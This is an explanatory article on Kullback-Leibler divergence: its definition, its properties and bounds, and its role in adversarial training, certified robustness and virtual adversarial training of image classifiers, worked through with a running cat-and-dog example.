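# Kullback-Leibler divergence and its use in training robust classifiers

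## What KL divergence is and what its value means

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes from information theory and statistics, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. Statisticians use it to compare a model with data, and engineers use it to calculate how many extra bits, on average, it takes to compress data with a code designed for the wrong distribution. In machine learning, it appears in many loss functions, which are the quantities that training minimizes.

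KL divergence is used to make classifiers robust. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of several labels, so its output is a probability distribution. If a tiny change to the photograph shifts that distribution, KL divergence measures the shift. Many robust training methods search for the small change that makes the divergence largest, then adjust the classifier to reduce it.

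### Surprise, entropy and cross-entropy

The definition starts from the surprise of a single event. If someone gives an event probability P beforehand and the event then happens, the surprise is −log P. A certain event carries no surprise, since log 1 = 0, and surprise grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The surprises of independent events add up, because two such events with probabilities a and b happen together with probability ab, and −log(ab) = −log a − log b. *Information Theory*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives examples from a pack of cards. Learning that a card is a heart carries 2 bits of surprise, learning that it is the three of spades carries about 5.7 bits, and learning the full order of a shuffled pack carries about 225.6 bits.

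KL divergence is measured in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms and in nats when computed with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The choice of base changes only the unit. Machine-learning software generally uses natural logarithms, so a figure without a named unit is usually in nats.

Now suppose that events follow a distribution P and that a forecaster expects exactly P. The forecaster's average surprise is the entropy of P:

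H(P) = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes i. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Suppose instead that events still follow P but the forecaster expects some other distribution Q. Outcome i turns up as often as before, with frequency P(i), but the surprise at seeing it is now −log Q(i). The average is the cross-entropy:

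H(P, Q) = −Σ P(i) log Q(i)

Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, and the two are equal only when Q = P. So a forecaster who uses any other Q has a higher average loss than one who uses P.

### The excess

KL divergence is the size of that payment:

KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)]

KL divergence can also be built outcome by outcome, as Verdú (2024) does in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, by subtracting the surprise at each outcome under P from the surprise at the same outcome under Q and averaging the differences over outcomes drawn from P. For continuous quantities with densities f and g, an integral replaces the sum: KL(P‖Q) = ∫ f(x) log [f(x)/g(x)] dx. If Q gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under P, the divergence is infinite because the surprise at that outcome under Q is infinite.

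When events follow P, even a forecaster who knows P perfectly has an average surprise of H(P), which nothing can remove. KL(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise per event for a forecaster who expects Q instead. People often call KL divergence "extra uncertainty", which is correct in this exact sense but misleading in most others. For example, Q need not be more uncertain than P.

KL divergence can be understood as the average number of extra bits per symbol that a code uses when it is designed for the wrong probabilities. An efficient binary code designed for a distribution Q gives outcome i a codeword of about −log₂ Q(i) bits, so more common outcomes get shorter codewords. Suppose four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the right lengths, and a long message averages 1.75 bits per symbol, which is the entropy. An engineer who wrongly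 assumed the symbols were equally likely would use 2 bits for each one. The extra 0.25 bits per symbol is KL(P‖Q), where P is the true distribution and Q is the one the engineer assumed.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. For an original photograph x, it returns the clean prediction p = (0.9, 0.1), meaning a 90% probability of cat and 10% of dog. For a slightly altered version x′, it returns the perturbed prediction q = (0.6, 0.4).

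| | p | q | Surprise if one expects p | Surprise if one expects q | Extra surprise from q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.405 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.303 | 0.916 | −1.386 |
| Average when labels follow p | | | 0.325 | 0.551 | 0.226 |
| Average when labels follow q | | | 0.984 | 0.673 | −0.311 |

The third row shows that when labels follow p, the entropy is 0.325, the cross-entropy is 0.551, and their difference, KL(p‖q), is 0.226 nats, or about 0.33 bits. The dog's entry in the last column is negative because q gives a dog a higher probability than p does. The average under p is never negative, even though entries for single outcomes can be. Here, the cat's small positive entry outweighs the dog's large negative one because cats are nine times as common.

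The bottom row reverses the roles, so labels follow q but the expectation is p. The order of the two distributions matters, and in this direction KL(q‖p) = 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311.

### Two quantities it gets mistaken for

KL(p‖q) is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p. Cross-entropy describes a person who expects q when the true frequencies are p. It averages the surprises in the table's "expects q" column with p's frequencies, which gives 0.551. The entropy of q averages the same column with q's own frequencies, which gives 0.673. "Extra uncertainty" is therefore a loose description of KL divergence, because it sounds like the entropy of q minus the entropy of p. In the example that difference is 0.673 − 0.325 = 0.348, which matches neither KL(p‖q) nor KL(q‖p).

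Confusing KL divergence with a difference in entropies would matter in training. If a perturbation turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), a confident "cat" becomes an equally confident "dog". The entropy difference is zero, while the KL divergence is 1.758. A penalty on the entropy difference would therefore do nothing to discourage the worst kind of failure. Unlike KL divergence, an entropy difference can also be negative.

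The two agree when Q is uniform over K outcomes, which may be one source of the confusion. Every outcome then has the same surprise, log K, so the average is log K whether it is weighted by P or by Q, and KL(P‖Q) equals log K − H(P). For the four-symbol code above, this is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average surprise at a label Y once the input X is known. It is computed from a single joint distribution over inputs and labels, whereas KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. Suppose a fair coin chooses between x and x′, and a label is drawn from the classifier's prediction for the chosen photograph. The conditional entropy of the label given the photograph is the average of 0.325 and 0.673, or 0.499. If the alteration had left the prediction at p, the conditional entropy would be 0.325, but the KL divergence between the two predictions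 would be zero.

Terminology varies between sources. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information* uses "conditional entropy (or relative entropy)" for the negative of KL divergence. Most authors, including Verdú, use "relative entropy" for KL divergence itself and keep "conditional entropy" for H(Y|X).

### Where it came from

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. In *On information and sufficiency*, Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalised his definition of information and applied it to the statistical problem of discrimination, which means deciding which of two populations a sample came from. They wrote that, for a statistician, two populations differ more the easier they are to tell apart with the best test.

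The argument runs through Bayes' rule. Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses about the source of an observation x. The rule implies that seeing x changes the log of the odds on H₁ against H₂ by exactly

log [P(x|H₁) / P(x|H₂)]

This is the information in x for telling the hypotheses apart. It is positive if x favours H₁, negative if x favours H₂, and zero if x is equally likely under both. Its average over observations from H₁ is the KL divergence from H₁'s distribution to H₂'s, which Kullback and Leibler described as the mean information for discrimination per observation.

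The Grand Locus' *Focus on* (2019) retells this with two ciphers. One uses 26 letters equally often, and the other uses 27, the same letters plus the German ß, also equally often. An analyst intercepts a message in the 26-letter cipher. Each letter is 27/26 times as probable under the correct hypothesis as under the other, so it adds log(27/26) = 0.0377 to the log-odds. A single letter is very little evidence, but after a hundred letters without a ß, the odds on the correct cipher have grown by a factor of about 44.

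The cat and dog predictions can be read the same way. If someone drew labels repeatedly from p, each draw would add 0.226 on average to the log-odds of p against q. Ten draws would typically multiply the odds by a little under ten. A divergence of 0.226 is therefore a modest but real difference, which someone could detect reliably from a few dozen labels but not from a handful.

Kullback and Leibler also proved that processing a sample cannot increase the information it carries for discriminating between two distributions. Processing preserves all of that information only when the result is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant. Merging two of a classifier's labels into one (say "tabby" and "Siamese" into "cat") can therefore only lower the KL divergence between two predictions or leave it unchanged.

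"Divergence" now usually means the value in one direction, but in 1951 it meant the sum of the values in both directions, which is 0.538 in the example. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already studied this sum. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists several other names for the one-directional quantity, including "information for discrimination", "I-divergence" and "directed divergence".

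### Logits, softmax and the usual training loss

A neural-network classifier does not compute probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score for each label, and these scores are its logits. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. With two labels, the clean prediction (0.9, 0.1) corresponds to a gap of log 9, about 2.20, and the perturbed prediction (0.6, 0.4) to a gap of log 1.5, about 0.41. Scaling the logits changes the gaps and therefore the probabilities. Doubling the clean logits, for example, would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.988, though the classifier would still choose the same label. Because an exponential is always positive, softmax never returns an exact zero, so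 the KL divergence between two softmax outputs is finite, though it can be very large.

Engineers train the classifier by adjusting the network's parameters to reduce a loss on correctly labeled inputs. The loss is usually cross-entropy, as the explainer *Cross-entropy and KL divergence* points out. For an input x with label y, it is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier assigns to y. This measures how surprised someone who trusts the classifier would be by the correct label.

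Minimising this loss also minimises a KL divergence. Suppose that people shown blurry photographs like x say "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, and call this label distribution r = (0.8, 0.2). If the classifier returns p = (0.9, 0.1), its average loss on such photographs is the cross-entropy H(r, p) = 0.5448. That splits into two parts:

H(r, p) = H(r) + KL(r‖p) = 0.5004 + 0.0444

The entropy H(r) comes from disagreement among the people, and changing the classifier cannot reduce it. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when p = r. Averaged over all inputs, H(r) is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is therefore the lowest average loss any classifier can reach.

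When every input has a single certain label, the minimum cross-entropy is zero, so cross-entropy equals KL divergence. If the photograph in the running example is certainly of a cat, the loss is 0.105 on the clean version and 0.511 on the perturbed one.

The same fact appears in statistics through maximum likelihood, the method of picking the model under which the observed data were most probable. The Grand Locus shows that, as the sample grows, the average log-probability of the data under each candidate model approaches its expected value, and the candidate with the highest expected value has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. This holds even when the true distribution is not among the candidates, which matters because no neural network matches the true distribution of labels exactly.

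### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A classifier with a low average loss can still fail badly on inputs chosen to make it fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. A one-step attack that shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

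Inputs of this kind are called adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines them formally. Given an input x that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is a valid input x′ within a distance ε of x that the classifier labels incorrectly. The changes the attacker may make form the perturbation set. In image work, the most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball, which lets every pixel value change by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, too small a change for most people to notice.

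The perturbed cat photograph is not an adversarial example under this definition, because its top label is still "cat", with probability 0.6. A test that checks only the top label would record no effect, but the KL divergence of 0.226 shows that the predicted probabilities changed. This sensitivity is much of the reason to include KL divergence in a training objective. It also means that a large divergence does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

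Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, S for the perturbation set, L for the loss (normally cross-entropy), and E for the average over inputs x with their labels y. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that change. If the inner problem could be solved exactly and the resulting loss were small enough on every input, no allowed attack could succeed.

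Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so in practice the inner search uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point in the perturbation set around x and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then returns the result to the perturbation set, which for an ℓ∞ ball means clipping any pixel that has moved further than ε. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack uses gradient ascent because the attacker wants to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size α = 2 and a radius of ε = 8.

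The loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and PGD might stop at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result is good evidence for the networks they tested, but it doesn't rule out isolated higher peaks or better attacks that don't use gradients.

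For the outer step, the training procedure holds each perturbed input fixed and updates the network on it as if it were an ordinary training image with the original label. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The strength of the inner attack mattered more. Networks trained against a one-step attack at the larger radii withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes returned the same label for every image.

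This procedure is ordinary adversarial training. Its loss compares the perturbed prediction with the label, whereas TRADES and the other methods based on KL divergence compare the perturbed prediction with the clean one.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst allowed change that a stated attack can find. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same type of network with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

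The last three figures are all for the same network, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. PGD on the cross-entropy loss has a weakness that Croce and Hein trace to softmax. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, and rounding can turn it into an exact zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its decisions.

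Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a remedy. It runs four fixed attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a search for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that needs no gradients. It counts the model as failing on an input if any attack succeeds. AutoAttack has become the common test of robust accuracy, and the RobustBench leaderboard lists an AutoAttack result for each of its defence models, which numbered more than 120 according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For one CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, with 87.14% clean accuracy, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of the 49 non-random models that Croce and Hein tested.

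## What a given divergence says about two predictions

In the running example, the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) between the clean prediction p = (0.9, 0.1) and the perturbed prediction q = (0.6, 0.4) is 0.226 nats. Whether that is large depends on what one wants to conclude from it. Several useful conclusions follow from the formula alone, including a limit on how far a prediction can move before its label changes.

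### Never negative, and zero only for equal predictions

The average extra surprise cannot fall below zero, a fact with the name Gibbs' inequality. The proof needs only that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = Q(i)/P(i) and averaging over the outcomes that P allows gives

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [Q(i)/P(i)] ≤ Σ P(i) [Q(i)/P(i) − 1] = Σ Q(i) − Σ P(i) ≤ 0

The last step holds because P's probabilities add up to 1 and Q's add up to at most 1 over the same outcomes. Equality holds only if every ratio is 1, which means Q = P.

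A penalty on KL(p‖q) therefore reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two predictions give every label the same probability. A classifier can reach that minimum and still be useless, for example by returning (0.9, 0.1) for every photograph.

### Why it is not a distance

Swapping the two distributions raises the running example's value from 0.226 to 0.311, because the divergence averages over outcomes drawn from the first distribution. The gap widens when one prediction is very confident. For p = (0.999, 0.001) and q = (0.6, 0.4), KL(p‖q) is 0.50 but KL(q‖p) is 2.09. KL(q‖p) is larger because "dog" comes up 40% of the time when labels follow q, but p gives it a probability of only 0.001. When labels follow p, "dog" almost never comes up, so the mismatch on that outcome contributes little to the average.

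KL divergence can be finite in one direction and infinite in the other. If P = (1, 0) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), then KL(P‖Q) is 0.105, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the probability of "dog" is 0.1 under Q and zero under P. A training loss can therefore use a label that gives one class probability 1 as the first argument, but not as the second. Between softmax outputs the divergence is always finite, but it has no upper limit. With p fixed at (0.9, 0.1), the divergence KL(p‖q) grows by about 0.1 × log 1000 = 0.69 nats each time q's probability of "dog" falls by a factor of 1,000.

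KL divergence also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.226, and from there to (0.3, 0.7) it is 0.192, a total of 0.418. The direct divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7) is 0.794. This happens because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so doubling a step roughly quadruples the divergence. If a photograph is changed twice and the divergence between predictions is bounded for each change, the sum of the two bounds may therefore not bound the divergence between the first and last predictions.

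### Processing cannot increase it

Kullback and Leibler showed that processing the outcomes cannot increase the divergence, a result now called the data-processing inequality. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) state it in *Information Measures* for any transformation of the outcomes, even a random one, if the same transformation is applied to both distributions.

Merging labels shows why. Suppose a classifier separates tabby cats, Siamese cats and dogs, and a perturbation moves its prediction from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The divergence is 0.434. Merging the two breeds into "cat" gives back the running example, with a divergence of 0.226. The difference of 0.208 is the divergence between the two predictions about the breed, given that the animal is a cat, multiplied by the clean probability of a cat. Neither factor can be negative, so merging cannot increase the divergence.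 Random processing cannot increase it either, because it is equivalent to adding a random choice that follows the same rule under both distributions, which leaves the divergence unchanged, and then discarding part of the result.

### How fast repeated labels separate two predictions

The Chernoff-Stein lemma relates KL divergence to how well P and Q can be told apart from samples. Suppose an analyst sees n labels, all drawn independently from either P or Q, and must decide which distribution produced them. A type I error means choosing Q when the labels came from P, and a type II error means choosing P when they came from Q. The analyst keeps the probability of a type I error below a fixed level and makes the probability of a type II error as small as possible. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) states that this smallest type II error probability shrinks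 exponentially in n at the rate KL(P‖Q).

After n labels from P, the log-odds of P against Q have grown by about n·KL(P‖Q). The analyst accepts P when the log-odds grow by about that much or more. Any sequence that passes is at most about exp(−n·KL(P‖Q)) times as probable under Q as under P, so the chance that Q produces a passing sequence is at most roughly exp(−n·KL(P‖Q)). The full proof also shows that no other test does better in the long run.

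With P = p and Q = q, each additional label eventually multiplies the type II error by exp(−0.226), or about 0.80. The lemma gives only this long-run rate, not the error for a particular number of labels. Suppose the analyst draws 50 labels and accepts p if at most nine are "dog". This test wrongly rejects p about 2.5% of the time and wrongly accepts it about once in 1,300 trials, whereas exp(−50 × 0.226) is about 1 in 80,000. Nobody needs to run such a test on a classifier, because it outputs its probabilities directly, so the lemma is useful here only for interpreting the size of the divergence.

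### Which direction to minimise

The order of the arguments matters most when someone fits a simple distribution Q to a complicated P that no available Q matches exactly. For example, P could be an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and Q a single bell curve with any centre and width.

Minimising KL(P‖Q) produces the curve with the same mean and variance as P. Its centre is 0 and its standard deviation is 3.16, so it covers both of P's peaks but peaks in the valley between them. Minimising KL(Q‖P) produces a curve that nearly coincides with one of P's peaks and is close to zero at the other.

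| Fitted Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

KL(P‖Q) averages over P's outcomes, half of which lie near −3. The narrow curve gives those outcomes almost no probability, so its KL(P‖Q) is large. KL(Q‖P) averages over Q's outcomes, and the narrow curve produces almost none near the peak it misses. Its KL(Q‖P) is only about log 2, or 0.69, because its density is about twice P's where nearly all its outcomes fall. The wide curve has a higher KL(Q‖P) because it often produces values in the valley between the peaks, where P is close to zero.

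Cross-entropy training minimises KL(r‖p), where r is the true label distribution and p is the classifier's prediction. Putting r first pushes the classifier to leave some probability on every label that people give, even if that spreads its prediction too widely. Researchers designing a robust training method must also choose the order when they compare a clean prediction with a perturbed one.

### From divergence to a change of label

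KL divergence limits how far the probabilities themselves can differ. Write ‖P − Q‖₁ for the sum of the absolute differences |P(i) − Q(i)|. Pinsker's inequality is

KL(P‖Q) ≥ ½ ‖P − Q‖₁²

In the running example, the absolute differences sum to 0.6, so the inequality guarantees a divergence of at least 0.18. The actual value is 0.226.

Half of that sum is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q) = ½‖P − Q‖₁. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, which is 0.3 here. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) uses this definition, but *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls* (2012) uses the name for the whole sum, so formulas in different papers can differ by a factor of two. With the first definition, Pinsker's inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2). For example, if the divergence is 0.02, no event's probability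 differs by more than 0.1.

One proof of Pinsker's inequality, which *Properties of a Generalized Divergence Related to Tsallis Relative Entropy* (2018) adapts to a wider family of divergences, merges the outcomes into two groups: those where P is at least as large as Q, and the rest. Merging leaves ‖P − Q‖₁ unchanged, because all the differences within a group have the same sign, and it cannot raise the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. So it is enough to prove the two-outcome case. If the first outcome has probability a under P and b under Q, the derivative of the divergence with respect to b is (b − a)/[b(1 − b)]. Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, the divergence grows at least as fast as 2(b − a)² as b moves away from a, which is Pinsker's bound for two outcomes.

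The constant ½ in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible in general. The proof in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) compares (½ + ε, ½ − ε) with (½, ½), where the two sides of the inequality agree more and more closely as ε shrinks. Away from even odds, the bound can be loose. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) presents a sharper version by Ordentlich and Weinberger, in which the constant rises when the second distribution makes an outcome rare. For KL(q‖p) with p = (0.999, 0.001) and q = (0.6, 0.4), Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.32, the sharper version gives 1.10, and the true value is 2.09. A small total variation does not limit how large KL divergence can be, because a single near-zero probability in the second distribution can make the divergence arbitrarily large.

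Pinsker's inequality turns into a statement about labels. Suppose the clean prediction gives its top label, label 1, a lead of m over the runner-up. If a perturbation puts another label j on top, then qⱼ ≥ q₁, and

(p₁ − q₁) + (qⱼ − pⱼ) = (p₁ − pⱼ) + (qⱼ − q₁) ≥ m

The left-hand side is at most ‖p − q‖₁. So any perturbed prediction that changes the label satisfies

KL(p‖q) ≥ m²/2

This bound holds for any number of labels, and also for KL(q‖p), since ‖p − q‖₁ is the same in both directions. For (0.9, 0.1), the lead is 0.8 and the bound is 0.32.

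With two labels the exact minimum is easy to find. The divergence rises as q moves away from p, so the cheapest way to lose the label is to stop at a tie, q = (½, ½). The cost of a tie is

p₁ log(2p₁) + p₂ log(2p₂)

For the prediction (0.9, 0.1), the exact minimum is 0.368, a little above the margin bound of 0.32. With more than two labels, the smallest divergence that removes the top label's lead comes from splitting the combined probability of the top two labels equally and leaving the others unchanged. A prediction of 0.5 for the top label, 0.3 for the runner-up and 0.2 for the rest has an exact minimum of 0.025 and a margin bound of 0.020.

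The threshold is different for the opposite direction. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives it for two labels as −½ log(4p₁p₂), which is 0.511 for (0.9, 0.1). *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a version for any number of labels using Rényi divergences, which approach KL divergence as their parameter α approaches 1.

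### Large divergences that change nothing

The margin bound guarantees that the label stays the same when the divergence is below the threshold, but a divergence above the threshold does not mean that the label changes. The threshold also varies widely from one input to another. Moving a prediction from (0.55, 0.45) to a tie gives a divergence of 0.005 nats. Moving one from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.50 nats, a hundred times as much, without changing the label.

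A large divergence can also come from a classifier becoming more confident in the same label. If a perturbation moves the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.99999, 0.00001), the divergence is 0.83, more than twice what a move to (0.5, 0.5) would give. A search for the largest KL(p‖q) can therefore settle on a change that doesn't help an attacker. If a training penalty averages divergence over many photographs, much of it may come from confident predictions that were in no danger of changing label, while a few label changes on uncertain predictions, each with a small divergence, barely affect the average.

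### Why PGD gives no certificate

If the divergence stayed below 0.368 for every allowed change to the cat photograph, no allowed change could alter its label. A proof of this for the whole perturbation set would be a certificate.

PGD cannot supply a certificate, because a certificate needs an upper bound on the maximum divergence and the largest divergence PGD finds is only a lower bound. If the best point PGD finds has a divergence of 0.20, some point it never visited may have a divergence of 0.50 and the label "dog". The field's history also gives good reason for caution. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a series of heuristic defences that later attacks broke, after which researchers began to turn towards provable ones.

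Some certificates bound the KL divergence without searching for an attack. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and an attacker changes the photograph by δ, the KL divergence between the distributions of noisy photographs before and after the attack is exactly ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. Because the network only processes these noisy photographs, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence between the two distributions of votes is no larger, however complicated the network is.

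If 90% of the vote goes to "cat", Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold of 0.511 means that no change shorter than about 1.01σ can alter the winner. This KL-based guarantee is weaker than the tight one for Gaussian noise, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which reaches 1.28σ for the same vote. Both guarantees apply to the vote, not to the original network's answer on the clean photograph. For a deep network they also hold only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample.

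### The families KL divergence belongs to

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(i) f( P(i)/Q(i) )

Here f is any convex function, meaning one that curves upwards or runs straight, with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Every f-divergence is non-negative and obeys the data-processing inequality, which makes the whole family usable for certificates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses the family against attackers who corrupt training data as well as test inputs. The method bounds one or more f-divergences between noisy versions of the clean and corrupted data, then certifies a prediction as safe if no distribution within those bounds would let the runner-up overtake the winning label.

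A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function G of a whole distribution and measures how far G at P lies above the tangent drawn at Q:

D_G(P, Q) = G(P) − G(Q) − ⟨∇G(Q), P − Q⟩

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If G is the negative entropy Σ P(i) log P(i), the Bregman divergence is KL divergence. If G is Σ P(i)², it is the squared distance Σ (P(i) − Q(i))². Each Bregman divergence measures how much more a forecaster loses on average by predicting Q instead of the true P, under some rule for scoring forecasts. The rule is the logarithmic score for KL divergence and a squared-error score for the squared distance.

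Jiao and colleagues prove that KL divergence, up to a constant factor, is the only divergence in both families, whatever the number of labels. The squared distance is not in both, and it can increase when labels are merged, even though merging cannot make two predictions easier to tell apart. Suppose a perturbation moves a prediction over tabby, Siamese and dog from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Merging the two cat breeds raises the squared distance from 0.135 to 0.18, while the KL divergence stays at 0.226. With only two labels there is nothing to merge, and Jiao and colleagues show that the squared distance then also obeys the data-processing inequality.

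The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric f-divergence built from KL divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, so it assigns every outcome at least half the probability that either of them does. Neither KL term can therefore exceed log 2, or 0.693, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite even when one distribution assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the other.

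| Clean p | Perturbed q | Top label | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.5) | Tie | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | Same | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.300 | 0.063 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.6, 0.4) | Same | 0.503 | 2.091 | 0.399 | 0.161 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | Changed | 1.758 | 1.758 | 0.800 | 0.368 |

KL(q‖p) is larger in the third row than in the fourth, even though only the fourth changes the label. The other three measures are larger in the fourth row, as expected, but all four are smallest for the tie, the only case where the slightest further change in the prediction could change the label. Replacing KL divergence with another measure of the gap between predictions therefore does not remove the mismatch with labels, because none of these measures accounts for how close the clean prediction already was to a tie.

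## Finding the change that moves a prediction most: virtual adversarial training

To penalise the largest divergence near an input, a training method must first find the change that produces it. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) was an early method that did this with KL divergence. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced VAT in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and tested it more widely in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They mainly wanted to reduce errors on ordinary test inputs, especially when most of the training images have no labels, rather than to resist attackers.

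### The objective

For each input x, VAT looks for the change r that moves the prediction furthest:

r* = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r) )

Here p(·|x) is the classifier's prediction for x, and ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, so the perturbation set is a round ball instead of the ℓ∞ ball of Mądry and colleagues. The training loss then has two terms:

average of −log p(y|x) over labelled inputs + α · average of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r*) ) over all inputs

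The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and α sets the weight of the second. The training procedure treats r* and the clean prediction p(·|x) as constants when it updates the network (a stop-gradient), so the second term affects the update only through the perturbed prediction. Miyato and colleagues treated both as constants because doing so lowered the test error. The derivative of r* with respect to the network's parameters was too volatile to help.

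The second term does not use labels. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change that most increases the loss on the correct label, so it requires that label. VAT uses the classifier's own current prediction instead, and "virtual" refers to this substitute label. An unlabelled photograph can therefore contribute to the second term as fully as a labelled one. This allows VAT to be used for semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

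The labelled examples and the stop-gradient both discourage the classifier from returning the same prediction for every input. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) tried a similar loss on unlabelled images without a stop-gradient or guessed labels. Their network learned to give every class the same probability on those images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance.

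Miyato and colleagues showed how unlabelled inputs help by training a network on two clusters of points in a plane, with eight points labelled and 1,000 unlabelled. Early in training, the boundary between the two predicted labels cut through the clusters, and the divergence was high at the points next to it. The penalty then pushed the boundary into the gap between the clusters, so the network predicted a single label for each cluster.

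### Why the search needs second derivatives

A search for r* cannot start at r = 0 and follow the gradient of the divergence, because the gradient there is zero. At r = 0 the perturbed prediction equals the clean one, so the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. Cross-entropy with a label does not have this problem, because its gradient at the clean input is usually not zero.

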